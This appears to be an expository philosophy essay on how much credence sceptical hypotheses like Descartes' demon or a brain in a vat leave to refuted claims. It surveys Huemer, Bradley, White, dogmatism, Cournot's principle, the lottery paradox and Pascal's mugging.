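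Some philosophers deny that the evidence is the same in both cases. They hold that when someone sees a real apple, her evidence includes the fact that it is an apple, while someone who sees a wax one lacks that evidence. If they are right, ordinary seeing rules out the demon altogether. Schwarz answers with a second version of his example, in which he puts out the wax apple only if the third and fourth decimal digits of the gravitational constant are both 9. They are 4 and 3, so the apple is real. If you could tell that it was real by looking at it, you could learn something about the strength of gravity by glancing at a desk. This is a good reason to think that the evidence is the same in both cases.

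Schupbach points out that the sceptic is arguing for committing to neither hypothesis, rather than for the vat, since "natural world or vat" can't be less probable than "natural world". One answer is that "natural world or vat" and "natural world" may both be probable enough to believe, while "vat" alone is not. Shogenji objects that if we may believe whatever is probable enough, we can deduce absurdities. In a lottery with one winner, we could believe that each ticket except the last will lose, and then deduce that the last one will win. This is a problem for rules about belief, but someone who gives the natural world a credence of 0.999999 has already left some probability for the vat.

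### How much credence the demon leaves

Consider again the theory that a certain mineral contains no iron, which starts with a credence of 1/2 and predicts that a test strip will stay white. The strip turns blue. Leave aside misreadings and contaminated batches, so that a blue strip is impossible if the theory is true and nobody is faking the result. The theory can then survive only if a demon is at work, and its credence after the test is

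**credence that a demon faked the evidence × credence in the theory if a demon did**

This is Ord and colleagues' formula with "the evidence is genuine" in place of "the argument is sound". The first term is 0 because genuine evidence rules the theory out.

To get a number, suppose that the prior probability of a demon is one in a million. That may be too high, since a detailed demon hypothesis is very complex, as *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) points out. Suppose also that a demon would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of faking this result, that a blue strip has a probability of 0.9 if the mineral contains iron, and that the theory is equally likely to be true with or without a demon.

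Before the test, the probability of iron, no demon and a blue strip is about 1/2 × 0.9, or 0.45. The probability of a demon and a faked blue strip is one in a million times 1 in 1,000, or one in a billion, and the theory is true in half of those cases. Every other possibility involves a different result, so the blue strip rules it out. The theory's credence is therefore half a billionth divided by 0.45, or about 1.1 in a billion.

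Conditionalizing has not changed the odds between the two remaining possibilities, so genuine iron is still 450 million times as probable as a demon who fakes a blue strip. But the credence that there is a demon has fallen from one in a million to about 2 in a billion, because this demon could have produced all sorts of experiences and was unlikely to choose a blue strip. If the demon instead copies the natural world, a blue strip is as likely with a demon as without one, so the credence stays at one in a million.

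The table shows how the result depends on the invented numbers. The 1% in the third row comes from *1% Skepticism* (Schwitzgebel, 2014). Schwitzgebel gives about that much credence to all radical deceptions and delusions together, including dreams and small or unstable computer simulations. He sees no good reason to give even one in a million to the hypothesis that aliens put his brain in a vat last night.

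| Prior of a deceiver | Chance that it would produce the blue strip | Chance that the theory is true if it did | Credence the theory keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1/2 | about 1 in 900 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.45, the same as the natural world | 1/2 | about 1 in 2 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1/2 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 450 billion |

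More tests may not lower these figures. If a demon who faked one blue strip would keep faking them, each new blue strip would be as probable with the demon as with real iron. The credence would then level off, as it did when every laboratory's strips came from the same contaminated batch.

### Why this is little help to a refuted claim

The contaminated batch left the theory with a credence of 1 in 10,000, about 90,000 times what the demon leaves it in the first row. Ordinary mistakes are common. Ord and colleagues think it reasonable to assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of error in each simple calculation, given that hospitals get 1% or 2% of drug doses wrong. So a person who says a refuted claim might be true because a demon might exist has usually picked one of the least important reasons to doubt the refutation. Bad strips, careless records and fraud all leave the claim more probability, and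 further tests can often rule them out.

The chance that the claim is true if a demon exists can also be much lower than 1/2. Descartes' scenario has no sky and no earth, so presumably it has no Moon either, which would make the claim false. For the claim to be true, the demon would have to leave a Moon in place, make it out of cheese and hide the fact. Suppose that one demon in a hundred would leave a Moon, and that one such Moon in a billion would be cheese. With the prior and the 1 in 1,000 chance from the first row, the credence that the Moon is made of cheese and a demon is hiding it is about one in 10²⁰, far below the one in 10¹⁵ that the earlier estimate allowed for errors of every kind.

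A gentler deception doesn't make a refuted claim much more probable either. Schwitzgebel reports the philosopher David Chalmers's point that if we lived in a computer simulation, cups and houses could still exist but would consist of something unexpected. In a large and stable simulation, the Moon could be made of rock in the same way, and the claim that it is made of cheese would still be false. The possibility of a demon adds nothing to the probability of "I do not exist" for the person considering it, because, as Descartes saw, a demon can deceive someone only if that person exists.

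The demon also gives no refuted claim an advantage over another. If it could fake evidence against a cheese Moon, it could just as easily fake evidence against a chalk Moon or a hollow one. If we assume that the demon faked the evidence without regard to the truth, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 between any of these claims and its denial, so it doesn't change the credences we would give them on the assumption of a demon. Someone who says the evidence against astrology could be a trick can say the same about the evidence against every rival of astrology.

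Unlike the demon, human deceivers have motives we can understand. A company that sells a drug has a reason to hide its side effects and no reason to invent them, so evidence that the company faked its trials raises the probability that the drug is harmful. The demon hypothesis would raise the probability of a refuted claim in the same way only if we had a reason to think the demon would rather hide that particular truth than invent evidence against a falsehood.

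Refuted arithmetical claims are a harder case. A perfect logician would give them probability 0 with or without a demon, but an ordinary person may worry that a demon, or a badly made mind, makes her get arithmetic wrong. If so, she can't trust the division that showed her that 51 is not prime. She also can't trust the division that gave her 1.1 in a billion for the mineral theory, so she can't use calculations like that one to work out how much credence such a thorough deception leaves for the claim that 51 is prime.

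### A demon who chose the priors

The demon could tamper with priors as well as with evidence and arithmetic. In *Rethinking priors*, Pruss (2023) imagines learning that a demon bent on misleading him produced all his original priors, which were consistent and regular. Subjective Bayesians think that no consistent, regular priors are irrational, so on their view he should conditionalize on this news like any other evidence. His new credence that he has a body would be the credence he already gave it, conditional on his seeming to have one and on such a demon existing.

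Pruss thinks this is the wrong response, and "so much the worse for subjective Bayesianism". He would put his preconceptions aside and start again, as Descartes did, though without insisting on certainty.

Conditionalizing looks inadequate here because it relies on conditional credences that the demon also chose. Someone who gives equal credence to every possible sequence of coin tosses has consistent and regular priors, but she learns nothing about future tosses from past ones. A demon that had given her those priors could keep her from learning without faking any tosses. It could also have arranged her credences so that discovering its role changed nothing else she believed.

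Pruss thinks the same holds if his priors came from a random process unrelated to the truth. He also applies this to single opinions. He has a strong intuition that consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, is false. Suppose he learned that, when he was a baby, a mad scientist had flipped a coin to decide whether to give him a high prior for consequentialism or for its denial. He says he would then have to rethink the question.

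A Bayesian can handle the scientist's coin by treating the intuition as evidence, like an instrument reading. Because of the coin, he would have been equally likely to have this intuition whether consequentialism was true or false. The likelihood ratio is 1, so he should ignore the intuition and rely on his other beliefs. This doesn't work if the intuition is his prior, because he has no earlier credence to return to. If the demon chose everything, the Bayesian also has no untouched beliefs to rely on, and any standard he used to pick better priors might be the demon's work too. Pruss admits that starting again might be doomed, but thinks it would be the Bayesian's only hope.

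A reader of the post asked whether we are all in this position already, since our brains make us believe in an external world without any reasoning. Pruss replied that this leads to scepticism only if how our brains are wired is independent of the facts, and that theists, for instance, don't think it is. Non-theists can point out that animals with badly wrong beliefs about cliffs and predators tend to die young. But that argument relies on biology, which relies on the senses, so it can't reassure someone who has learned that a demon chose her priors.

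But almost nobody has learned that this is true. A person who merely admits the possibility can give it a small credence, as she did with the demon who faked the blue strip, and keep using her priors. If she learned that it was true, she would lose her reason to trust the one in a million and the 1/2 used in the calculation, and therefore the resulting 1.1 in a billion.

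## Whether the evil demon is improbable

The one-in-a-million probability in those calculations was invented, and a sceptic can ask what justifies it. We can't estimate the probability by counting demons, so any case for a low number has to rest on comparing the demon hypothesis with the ordinary view of the world, both on how well each predicts our experiences and on how probable each was before we had any.

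### The sceptic's eight steps

In place of the demon, philosophers now often discuss scientists who keep a brain alive in a vat and use a supercomputer to give it experiences. Huemer states the sceptic's argument in eight steps. Applied to a woman who believes that she lives in the ordinary world, they are:

1. She may reasonably believe in the ordinary world only if she may reasonably reject the vat.
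2. She may reasonably reject the vat only if she has a reason that doesn't depend on experience, or if her experiences are evidence against it.
3. She has no reason against the vat that doesn't depend on experience.
4. The vat hypothesis predicts her experiences exactly as they are.
5. Whatever a hypothesis predicts is not evidence against it.
6. So her experiences are not evidence against the vat (from 4 and 5).
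7. So she may not reasonably reject the vat (from 2, 3 and 6).
8. So she may not reasonably believe in the ordinary world (from 1 and 7).

Huemer grants that the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis has a probability above zero, but he finds this uninteresting because practically everything does. He wants to show that the probability is low enough to reject the hypothesis.

He answers that the vat hypothesis can mean two things. On a broad reading, some scientists are giving a brain some experiences or other, and step 4 is false. On a narrow reading, they are giving it exactly these experiences, and step 3 is false.

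### A screen of random pixels

Huemer wrote a program to show how little the broad hypothesis predicts. It gave each pixel on a 1,000 by 1,000 screen a random colour out of 16.7 million. He generated 200 images, which all looked like static on an untuned television. The number of possible images has more than seven million digits, and they include a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, but he is sure that nobody would see one in a lifetime of watching.

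He makes a similar point about the experiences a computer could give a brain. Nearly all the possible sequences are meaningless noise, so if each is equally likely, the chance of getting experiences that even seem to show lasting objects is almost zero.

The sceptic can reply that the scientists don't choose the brain's experiences at random. If they want it to have orderly experiences, it will have them, however rare such experiences are among all the possible ones. Huemer agrees that this is a better way to look at it, because the scientists' aims would explain the experiences. But he points out that they could have many other aims. They might want to give the brain pleasure or the sensation of purple, entertain it, make art, improve its morals or show it what their own future might be like. Several of these make more sense to him than perfectly imitating a bland life in the early twenty-first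 century. The scientists would also need equipment that never failed or lagged and a vast program with no noticeable bugs, and Huemer says that even his own hundred-line programs have bugs.

The points about equipment and bugs don't apply to Descartes' demon, who has supreme power and needs no computer. That leaves only the demon's aims, and Descartes gave him one, to deceive. To make people believe in a world that isn't there, the demon has to send experiences that look like some world, so he would not send static. He could still choose a world with talking animals, or one whose laws kept changing.

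### Writing the experiences into the theory

A sceptic can make the hypothesis predict everything by adding that the deceiver wants to produce exactly these experiences. Huemer answers with the rules of probability:

**P(a deceiver who sends orderly experience) = P(a deceiver) × P(orderly experience | a deceiver)**

If a deceiver has a prior of 1 in 100 and one deceiver in 1,000 would send orderly experience, the narrow hypothesis has a prior of 1 in 100,000. It predicts orderly experience a thousand times better than the broad one but starts out a thousand times less probable. In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, a later exchange of blog posts with the economist Bryan Caplan, Huemer summed this up as "no free lunch".

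Other theories have the same fault as the evil demon. Newton explained why the planets move in ellipses, sweeping out equal areas in equal times. A rival theory is that God simply pushes the planets along those paths. God could have pushed them along any others, or along these until New Year's Day and different ones afterwards, so this theory gives the observed motions a tiny probability. Adding that God prefers exactly these paths makes the motions probable, but it makes the theory's prior probability tiny instead.

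Caplan agreed that the narrow hypothesis has a lower prior, but asked why anyone should call that prior low. He pointed out that the main use of a brain in a vat in fiction is to simulate reality. He thinks everything depends on the real world having a high prior of its own.

Caplan's objection could make a large difference to the probability of a deceiver. Huemer sees no reason to give the broad vat hypothesis a much higher prior than the ordinary world, since the two are about equally simple and general. Suppose they start out equal, and the ordinary world had an even chance of producing orderly experience. If one deceiver in 1,000 would produce it, the odds against a deceiver are 500 to 1, and the credence in one is about 0.2%. If Caplan is right about what deceivers want, and one in ten would produce it, the odds are only 5 to 1 and the credence is about 17%. Huemer declines to estimate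 the proportion. His argument gives a good reason to think the ordinary world more probable than the vat, but how much more probable depends on a guess about what deceivers would want.

### Whether the ordinary world is just as vague

The sceptic can also say that "I perceive a real world" predicts very little, since a creature with reliable senses might have been an octopus, or lived on Mars or in the twenty-sixth century. Huemer replies that details such as the colour of a tablecloth are improbable on any broad theory, so we should compare the theories on broad features that either might explain. He argues that the ordinary world explains why experience seems to show lasting objects and contains no apparent glitches, and that the brain-in-a-vat theory does not.

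A physical world could have been chaotic, with colours and shapes scattered at random through space and time, and accurate perception of it would have looked like static. Huemer concedes this and adds to the ordinary view the assumption that the world contains lasting objects that obey laws. He thinks this gives the ordinary view no unfair advantage, because the vat story needs the same assumption for its brain, vat and computer. Given this assumption, we should expect orderly experience in the ordinary world, while in the vat it still depends on what the scientists want.

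This is a good reply to someone who believes in vats, but a weaker one to Descartes, whose demon could exist without any physical objects. When we compare the ordinary view with a bodiless demon, we have to lower the ordinary view's prior to account for the laws it assumes. If we counted possible physical worlds as Huemer counted images, nearly all of them would be chaotic, and we would have to lower that prior as much as he lowers the deceiver's. To avoid this, we have to give a world with a few simple laws far more credence than its share of the possibilities.

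Schwarz argues that everybody already makes a judgement of this kind. Anyone who infers from earlier black ravens that the next one will be black must have started with a bias towards uniform sequences. The philosopher Nilanjan Das considers it a problem to assume a similar bias against sceptical possibilities without evidence, but Schwarz replies that learning from experience already requires such a bias. His argument is persuasive against a person who trusts science and doubts only the external world, though it doesn't establish how strong the bias should be. Schwarz gives some credence to being a brain in a vat.

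### The simpler explanation

The idea that a real world is the best explanation of our experiences goes back at least to John Locke in the seventeenth century. In 1990 Jonathan Vogel defended it against the possibility of a deceiver who uses a computer to produce our experiences. The computer holds a record for each object we think we see, including its apparent position, and the records change just as the objects would. In the ordinary world, two billiard balls are never in the same place because solid things can't share a place. A computer can store the same position in two records, so the sceptic has to add a rule forbidding it. Vogel concluded that the ordinary world explains the same experiences with fewer assumptions.

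In 2013 the philosopher M. B. Gifford objected that the ordinary view also needs extra rules. A ball can be round without looking round to anybody, so a full explanation must include laws that connect objects with experiences. The deceiver's computer needs such connections too, but both lists of rules are then long, and it is no longer obvious which is shorter.

Bradley asks how much simplicity could help the case against scepticism, even if it does favour the ordinary world. He supposes that the ordinary world and its sceptical rivals all entail every detail of a person's experience, so experience can't favour any of them and only the priors matter. He then grants the opponents of scepticism two principles that favour simple hypotheses.

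Bradley's first argument starts from the fact that there is a limit to how simple a theory can be but no limit to how complicated it can be. The priors of all the possible theories add up to 1, so they must eventually shrink as complexity grows. He adds that it would be arbitrary to make some middling degree of complexity the most probable, so the simplest theory gets the highest prior.

Deception can be made more complicated in this way. At level 1 there is a single universe with no simulations. At level 2, somebody in that universe builds a simulation whose inhabitants take it for reality. At level 3, those inhabitants build a simulation of their own, and so on without end. A demon might also be the victim of a greater demon, and a dreamer might dream of dreaming. Each level adds complexity, so each should be less probable than the one before.

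The argument therefore favours the ordinary world over any particular depth of deception. But Bradley concludes that this support is small and that the simulated possibilities taken together are more probable than the ordinary world. Since there are infinitely many levels, he thinks the difference between the first and second levels may be vanishingly small.

That conclusion depends on how fast the priors shrink, which neither principle determines. A deeper level also doesn't have to mean that you are deceived, because a universe that contains a simulation contains undeceived people too. The table shows three ways to distribute the priors. Its last column assumes that every universe in the hierarchy has the same number of people and that you are equally likely to be any of them.

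| Prior of each level compared with the one before | Prior of level 1 | Chance that you are not deceived |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.90 | about 0.95 |
| One half | 0.50 | about 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.01 | about 0.05 |

All three rows obey Bradley's rule that simpler levels get more probability. The third row is close to what he has in mind, and it makes deception almost certain. Someone who thinks each extra layer of reality adds a lot of complexity will prefer the first. The ordinary world would also get less probability if simulated people greatly outnumbered unsimulated ones, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that they might. Bradley notes that his first argument still helps here, because it lowers the probability that we live in a world with simulations.

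Bradley's second argument is that, when two hypotheses get equal credence, the one with more versions has less credence per version. Suppose level 1 and level 2 each get a credence of 1/2, and we ask only whether Newton's laws hold in each universe. Level 1 has two versions, one where they hold and one where they don't. Level 2 has four, because the answer can differ between the two universes. If we split each level's credence equally, every version of level 1 gets 1/4 and every version of level 2 gets 1/8. Adding questions, such as whether the deceiver acts on purpose or what the simulation runs on, widens the gap. Bradley suggests that Vogel's point about space could be understood as an argument of this type.

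But this leaves the total for each level unchanged. It shows that our world with its particular laws is more probable than any fully described deception, which does little to reassure someone worried about being deceived in some way or other. Bradley allows that his arguments could be combined with Huemer's, because his concern only the priors, while Huemer objects to the broad hypothesis because of its predictions. Combining them helps only if a deceiver would seldom produce experiences like ours, so the case again depends on a guess about the deceiver's aims.

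### Evidence that a deceiver predicts

Perhaps the argument shouldn't start with priors. The philosopher James Pryor defends a view he calls dogmatism. On this view, when it looks to you as if there is a hand in front of you, you have a reason to believe there is one, and this reason doesn't rest on any prior reason to reject demons or vats. Further evidence can defeat the reason, but you don't need to rule that out in advance. If someone asks why you think there is an apple on the table, "because I see it" is a good answer. Someone with a hand is not a handless brain in a vat, so your reason to believe in the hand also seems to be a reason to reject the vat. If so, the sceptic's fifth step is wrong.

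White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argues that experience cannot supply the reason to reject the deceiver, so you must have had it already. His argument uses Bayes' theorem. If a deceiver was certain to produce a given experience, then

**new credence in the deceiver = old credence in the deceiver ÷ probability of the experience**

The probability of the experience is never more than 1, so dividing by it cannot lower the credence, and raises the credence whenever the experience was not certain beforehand.

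Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.01 in a demon who is certain to give her a particular experience, and 0.99 in a real world where the experience has an even chance of occurring. The overall probability of the experience is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.505. After she has it, her credence in the demon is 0.01 ÷ 0.505, or about 0.02, nearly twice what it was.

Ten such experiences in a row would raise her credence to about 91% only if she had started with a credence of 0.01 in a demon who intended that exact series. Ten experiences that could each go either way make 1,024 possible series. If she has no idea which one the demon prefers, her credence of 0.01 in a demon is split evenly among 1,024 versions of him, at about 1 in 100,000 each. After the ten experiences, only the version who intended that series remains, with a credence of 0.01. Her credence in him has risen a thousandfold, but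 her credence that there is a demon of some kind is the same as when she started. If many of the possible demons would have sent her static, that total would have fallen, as Huemer says it should. So White's result shows only that experience never counts against a demon who planned it, which is compatible with experience counting against demons in general.

Moretti, in *In defence of dogmatism*, retells White's example of a man who goes to sleep while somebody draws one of three cards from a hat. Depending on the card, his hands will be replaced with perfect fakes, left alone, or cut off to leave stumps. When he wakes and raises an arm, he seems to see a hand. His credence that he does not have a fake hand should fall from 2/3 to 1/2, because the stumps card can't have been drawn. His credence that he has a real hand should rise from 1/3 to 1/2, but it can never exceed his credence that the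 hand is not a fake. He can therefore become confident that it is real only if he was already at least as confident that it wouldn't be a fake.

McBride (2017), in *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, considers a similar case, where a table is equally likely to be red or white and has a one in three chance of being lit by a red lamp. When the table looks red, the probability that it is red rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the probability that it is a white table under a red lamp rises from 0.167 to 0.25. The table is therefore three times as likely to be red as to be white under a red lamp, both before and after the look. McBride thinks dogmatists have an obvious response, which is to deny that a reason to believe something is also a reason to believe what plainly follows from it, but he finds this so implausible that he thinks dogmatism is very likely false.

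### Changing the logic or the evidence

Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, defend dogmatism by questioning the logic behind the calculation. Ordinary probability theory assumes that every claim is either true or false, so any credence that a claim gains, its negation must lose. Intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians and philosophers prefer, does not assume this. Credences in a claim and its negation can then add up to less than 1, and new evidence can raise both. Jehle and Weatherson prove that a person with any doubt about which logic is correct can have coherent credences on which an appearance raises her credence that it isn't misleading, even if she doesn't accept intuitionistic logic.

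Smith, in *Intuitionistic Probability and the Bayesian Objection to Dogmatism*, shows that this defence has implausible consequences. Suppose you look at your thigh and seem to see a mole. For the defence to work, you must have doubted beforehand whether there was any fact of the matter about whether you were a brain in a vat with such an appearance, and the appearance must then have reassured you that there was. You must also have doubted whether there was any fact of the matter about whether you seemed to see a mole, though it is hard to think of a plainer question. The same would apply to seeming to sit down or to breathe.

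Even if a dogmatist accepts all this, credence in the deceiver does not fall. In Smith's illustration, the hypothesis that you are a brain in a vat with a mole-like appearance and its negation each start at 1/3, with the remaining 1/3 assigned to neither. The appearance raises both to 1/2, so it supports the vat hypothesis as much as its negation. Smith thinks the problem lies in dogmatism itself, whatever the theory of probability. Someone who feared that he was in a simulation where he had a mole would hardly be reassured by finding one.

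Moretti accepts the usual rules of probability but questions how White describes the evidence. White's calculation starts from the belief "it appears to me that this is a hand". For Pryor, the evidence is the experience itself, which presents the hand directly and not as an appearance. A fake hand would make the belief true, but it conflicts with the experience, which presents a real hand. So Moretti thinks the experience might count against the hypothesis that the hand is fake, even though the belief about the experience counts in favour of it.

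He admits this doesn't last. Suppose a reliable oracle told you yesterday that a certain wall would look red to you at noon today, and you worked out then how probable this made it that the wall was red. When noon comes and the wall looks red, you should not change your mind again. The belief about the experience overrides the experience wherever you can calculate what the belief supports. A small child who never thinks about her experiences may keep the reason Pryor describes, but an adult who has started to wonder about demons has to do the calculation.

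Pryor's defenders can still say that nobody can do the calculation, because there is no evidence from which to set the demon's prior. Moretti thinks dogmatism may then have an answer to scepticism. But if simplicity or explanatory power can set priors, as Huemer and Bradley suppose, the calculation can be done, and its result depends on those priors. Either way, dogmatism at best gives us a reason to keep believing that we have hands, without giving the demon a low probability.

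### How improbable the demon is

The positions give very different credences to a deceiver of some kind.

| Position | Credence in a deceiver |
|---|---|
| Huemer, if all possible experiences are equally likely | Vanishing |
| Huemer, if the deceiver's aims decide | Small if few deceivers want to imitate ordinary life, substantial if many do |
| Schwarz | Small, from a general preference for uniformity |
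| Bradley | Substantial, possibly above 1/2 |
| White | Must already be low for anyone who may trust her eyes |
| Jehle and Weatherson | No lower after an experience the deceiver intended |
| Moretti | Without a value, or whatever simplicity and explanation make it |

We shouldn't take the vanishingly small figure at face value, because it depends on a philosophical argument about how to divide up the possibilities. The formula of Ord and colleagues applies to such arguments as well as to physics. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that Huemer's method of counting possible experiences is wrong, and the probability of a deceiver would be 1 in 1,000 in that case, the credence in a deceiver should be at least 1 in 100,000. Bradley's figure is no more secure, since it requires priors that barely shrink from one layer to the next. A small credence is easier to defend than either figure, and one in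 a million is at the low end of what these arguments support.

For most refuted claims, the credence given to the demon makes little difference. Even if it were 1/2, the earlier guesses about what a demon would do with the Moon would put the credence that the Moon is cheese and a demon is hiding it at about 1 in 200 billion. The theory that a mineral contains no iron would keep more credence, because it might be as likely to be true as false if a demon existed. If the credence in a demon who copies the natural world perfectly were 1/2, this theory would keep a credence of about 1/4 after blue strips had refuted it. But that requires a demon who leaves the mineral in place and disguises what it contains.

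## When a near-zero credence may be treated as false

Someone who has seen the evidence about the Moon may still give a credence of one in 10¹⁵ to the claim that it is made of cheese. If a child asks her whether it is, she will say no, and nobody will think she has overstated the case. How small a credence must be to justify a plain "no" is a separate question from whether she may also act as if it were 0, which depends on what is at stake.

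### Cournot's principle

The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli, whose book on probability came out in 1713, thought people should treat a thing as certain if its probability falls imperceptibly short of certainty. According to Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, he wanted magistrates to settle whether 99/100 was enough or 999/1000 was needed. In 1843 Antoine Cournot argued for what is now called Cournot's principle, that probability theory bears on the physical world only because events of vanishingly small probability don't happen. For example, a heavy cone could in principle stand balanced on its point, but nobody will ever see one do it.

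Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability its modern axioms in 1933, spent two pages of his book on how they apply to the world. Shafer and Vovk (2006) translate those pages in full in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*. Under his Principle B, one can be practically certain that an event with a very small probability will not happen on a single trial. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, points out that one must name the event before the trial, a condition Kolmogorov left unstated.

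The restriction to a single trial matters because an event with a one in a million chance has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million independent trials. The restriction to events named beforehand matters because somebody wins every lottery, though each winner's chance was tiny. Gurevich and Passmore relax the second restriction to cover events that nobody named beforehand but that have a strikingly simple description. Their real example is Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat and county clerk in New Jersey, who drew lots for the top line on the ballot. Democrats got it 40 times out of 41. Fair draws would favour them that heavily about once in 50 billion times, and anyone might have worried in advance that the clerk's own party would nearly always win.

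There is no agreed threshold for a "very small" probability. The French mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in 10⁶ on the human scale, one in 10¹⁵ on the scale of the Earth and one in 10⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos. Gurevich and Passmore leave the figure to each field.

Kolmogorov was writing about trials that one can repeat without limit, and the Moon's composition is not the outcome of such a trial. The nearest equivalent to a trial here is the act of checking a claim. If a method of refuting claims goes wrong one time in a million, a person who picks one claim and then refutes it by that method can be practically certain that the method has worked.

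Kolmogorov added that if two claims are each practically certain, it is also practically certain, though slightly less so, that both are true. But he warned that when the number of claims is very large, practical certainty about each one implies nothing about whether all of them are true. Suppose someone has refuted 20,000 unrelated claims and gives each a credence of 1 in 10,000. She can be practically certain that each one is false, but the chance that all of them are false is only about 14%.

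The problem disappears if the credences are exactly 0, because 20,000 zeros still add up to 0. Kolmogorov remarked that an event of probability 0 might occur in a long enough series of trials. Vovk shows that this remark is consistent with the first five of Kolmogorov's axioms but contradicts the sixth, which Kolmogorov introduced later in the book.

### A million losing tickets

On the threshold view, believing a claim means having a high enough credence in it, say at least 0.99. By that standard the woman believes that the Moon is not made of cheese, and she can do so while admitting a small chance that she is wrong.

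The lottery paradox is a problem for the view that a claim with near-zero credence may be treated as false. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and one winner. If someone believes of each ticket that it will lose, and may also believe whatever follows from her beliefs, then she may believe that every ticket will lose, although she knows that one will win.

Vovk notes that Kolmogorov's warning prevents the paradox because it rules out joining so many near-certainties. At a threshold of 0.99, she may believe that none of 10,000 particular tickets will win, but not that none of 10,001 will. The drawback is that she can no longer assume she may believe whatever follows logically from her beliefs.

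The same problem arises outside lotteries. Keefe (2026), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, describes an author who believes every statement in her carefully researched book but also believes that at least one of them is false, since everyone makes mistakes. This is the preface paradox. The person with 20,000 refuted claims is in the same position.

Some people think that one shouldn't believe a lottery ticket will lose, however large the lottery. Yet they believe that their car is where they parked it, which may be less probable. Huemer suggests that this is because the lottery player knows that her reason for thinking ticket 7 will lose is an equally good reason for thinking the winning ticket will lose, so she knows that her grounds support a falsehood. The driver doesn't know that her memory of parking the car supports any falsehood.

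If Huemer is right, a refuted claim is usually more like the car than the ticket. A person who rejects cheese, chalk and wax as materials for the Moon doesn't know that it is made of one of them, and her reasons for rejecting them don't count equally against rock. So she may believe outright that the Moon is not made of cheese.

It is hard to decide when two people, or two claims, have the same grounds. Thieves take some cars every day, and the owners remember parking them as vividly as people whose cars are still there. Huemer counts "very closely parallel" grounds as well as identical ones, which leaves open how similar the grounds must be. Someone who rejects a claim only because a published experiment contradicts it knows that published experiments have supported falsehoods. But someone who knows the Moon's density, the minerals in the samples and how the solar system works has grounds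 that nobody has seen fail.

### Belief as having no doubts for now

Roger Clarke argued in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013) that to believe something is to have credence 1 in it, and that a person's credences depend partly on which alternatives she takes seriously at the time. An engineer designing a lunar drill considers different kinds of rock but never cheese, so in that setting her credence that the moon is made of cheese is 0. When she buys a lottery ticket, she takes the possibility of winning seriously, so she doesn't believe that she will lose.

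Clarke's view has no arbitrary threshold, since having no doubt is different from having a little. It also lets people reason from their beliefs by ordinary logic, because if two claims each have credence 1, so does their conjunction.

Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, holds that a person's full beliefs determine what counts as a serious possibility for her, and that she spreads her credence only over those possibilities. She has to defend a full belief only if she has good reason to doubt it. She can also give up a full belief, which Levi treats as a different process from learning something new.

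Someone who treats a refuted claim as false must be able to reconsider it when new evidence supports it. Suppose Lindley's astronauts bring back their sample of cheese from the moon. Conditionalizing can't raise the engineer's credence from 0, so she has to take seriously again the claim that the moon is made of cheese and give it some credence.

She now has to give the claim a credence. If she goes back to 1 in 10¹⁵ and the sample has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, she ends up at 1 in 10¹², and she should still suspect a hoax. If she instead gives cheese 1 in 100 because it now seems worth considering, the same sample takes her to about 91%. So she needs some record of how improbable the claim was before she stopped considering it. That record serves the same purpose as a tiny credence, so the view can't replace the small number, though it describes well how people set refuted claims aside.

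Keefe rejects the view for other reasons. Someone may readily say that her bank opens on Saturdays, then hesitate when a friend's life depends on it, though she has learned nothing new about the bank. Arguably her credence has stayed the same. Keefe distinguishes belief from certainty and accepts that some states are borderline cases of belief.

### One in a billion, for a shopper and for the world

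How probable we think a claim is doesn't by itself determine how we should act. Suppose good experiments have refuted the claim that a certain food additive eventually kills everyone who eats it, but we still give the claim a credence of one in a billion.

A shopper with about forty years left to live can avoid the additive by walking five minutes to another shop. Forty years is about 1.3 billion seconds, so a billionth of it is a little over one second. The walk takes far more time than it saves on average, so she should buy the bread in front of her.

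Now suppose an official has to decide whether to put the additive in all the world's salt, which 8 billion people eat. The expected number of deaths is 8 billion divided by a billion, or eight. If her government normally spends up to $10 million to save a life, she should be willing to spend up to $80 million to remove the risk. She has the same credence as the shopper and may believe just as firmly that the additive is harmless, but she can't ignore a one-in-a-billion risk.

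### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying credences by stakes seems to lead to absurd results if the stakes can grow without limit. Yudkowsky raised the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. In return the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. Pascal gives this a credence of one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The expected gain is 100 happy days against the loss of one, so he hands over the wallet.

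The stakes in Pascal's mugging are finite, so Pascal can't escape by denying that anything has infinite value. Being more sceptical doesn't help either, because the mugger can raise his offer. Yudkowsky considered priors that halve with each extra bit needed to write a hypothesis down. The number ten to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ takes about a dozen characters to write, which at eight bits each lowers the prior by a factor of about 10²⁹. That reduction is negligible compared with a number that has 10¹⁰⁰ digits.

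One answer is that the credence should fall at least as fast as the promise grows. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a Pascal who tries this. His credence in getting x days is 1 divided by a million times (x + 1,000), so no promise has an expected value of more than a millionth of a day. The mugger replies that for any offer of x days, 2ˣ colleagues are silently making the same offer. Pascal gives that story a credence of one in 10¹⁸, but this still raises the expected value of an 85-day offer to about three days, and larger offers are worth more. He could choose a credence that falls even faster, but his reason for choosing it would be to keep his wallet.

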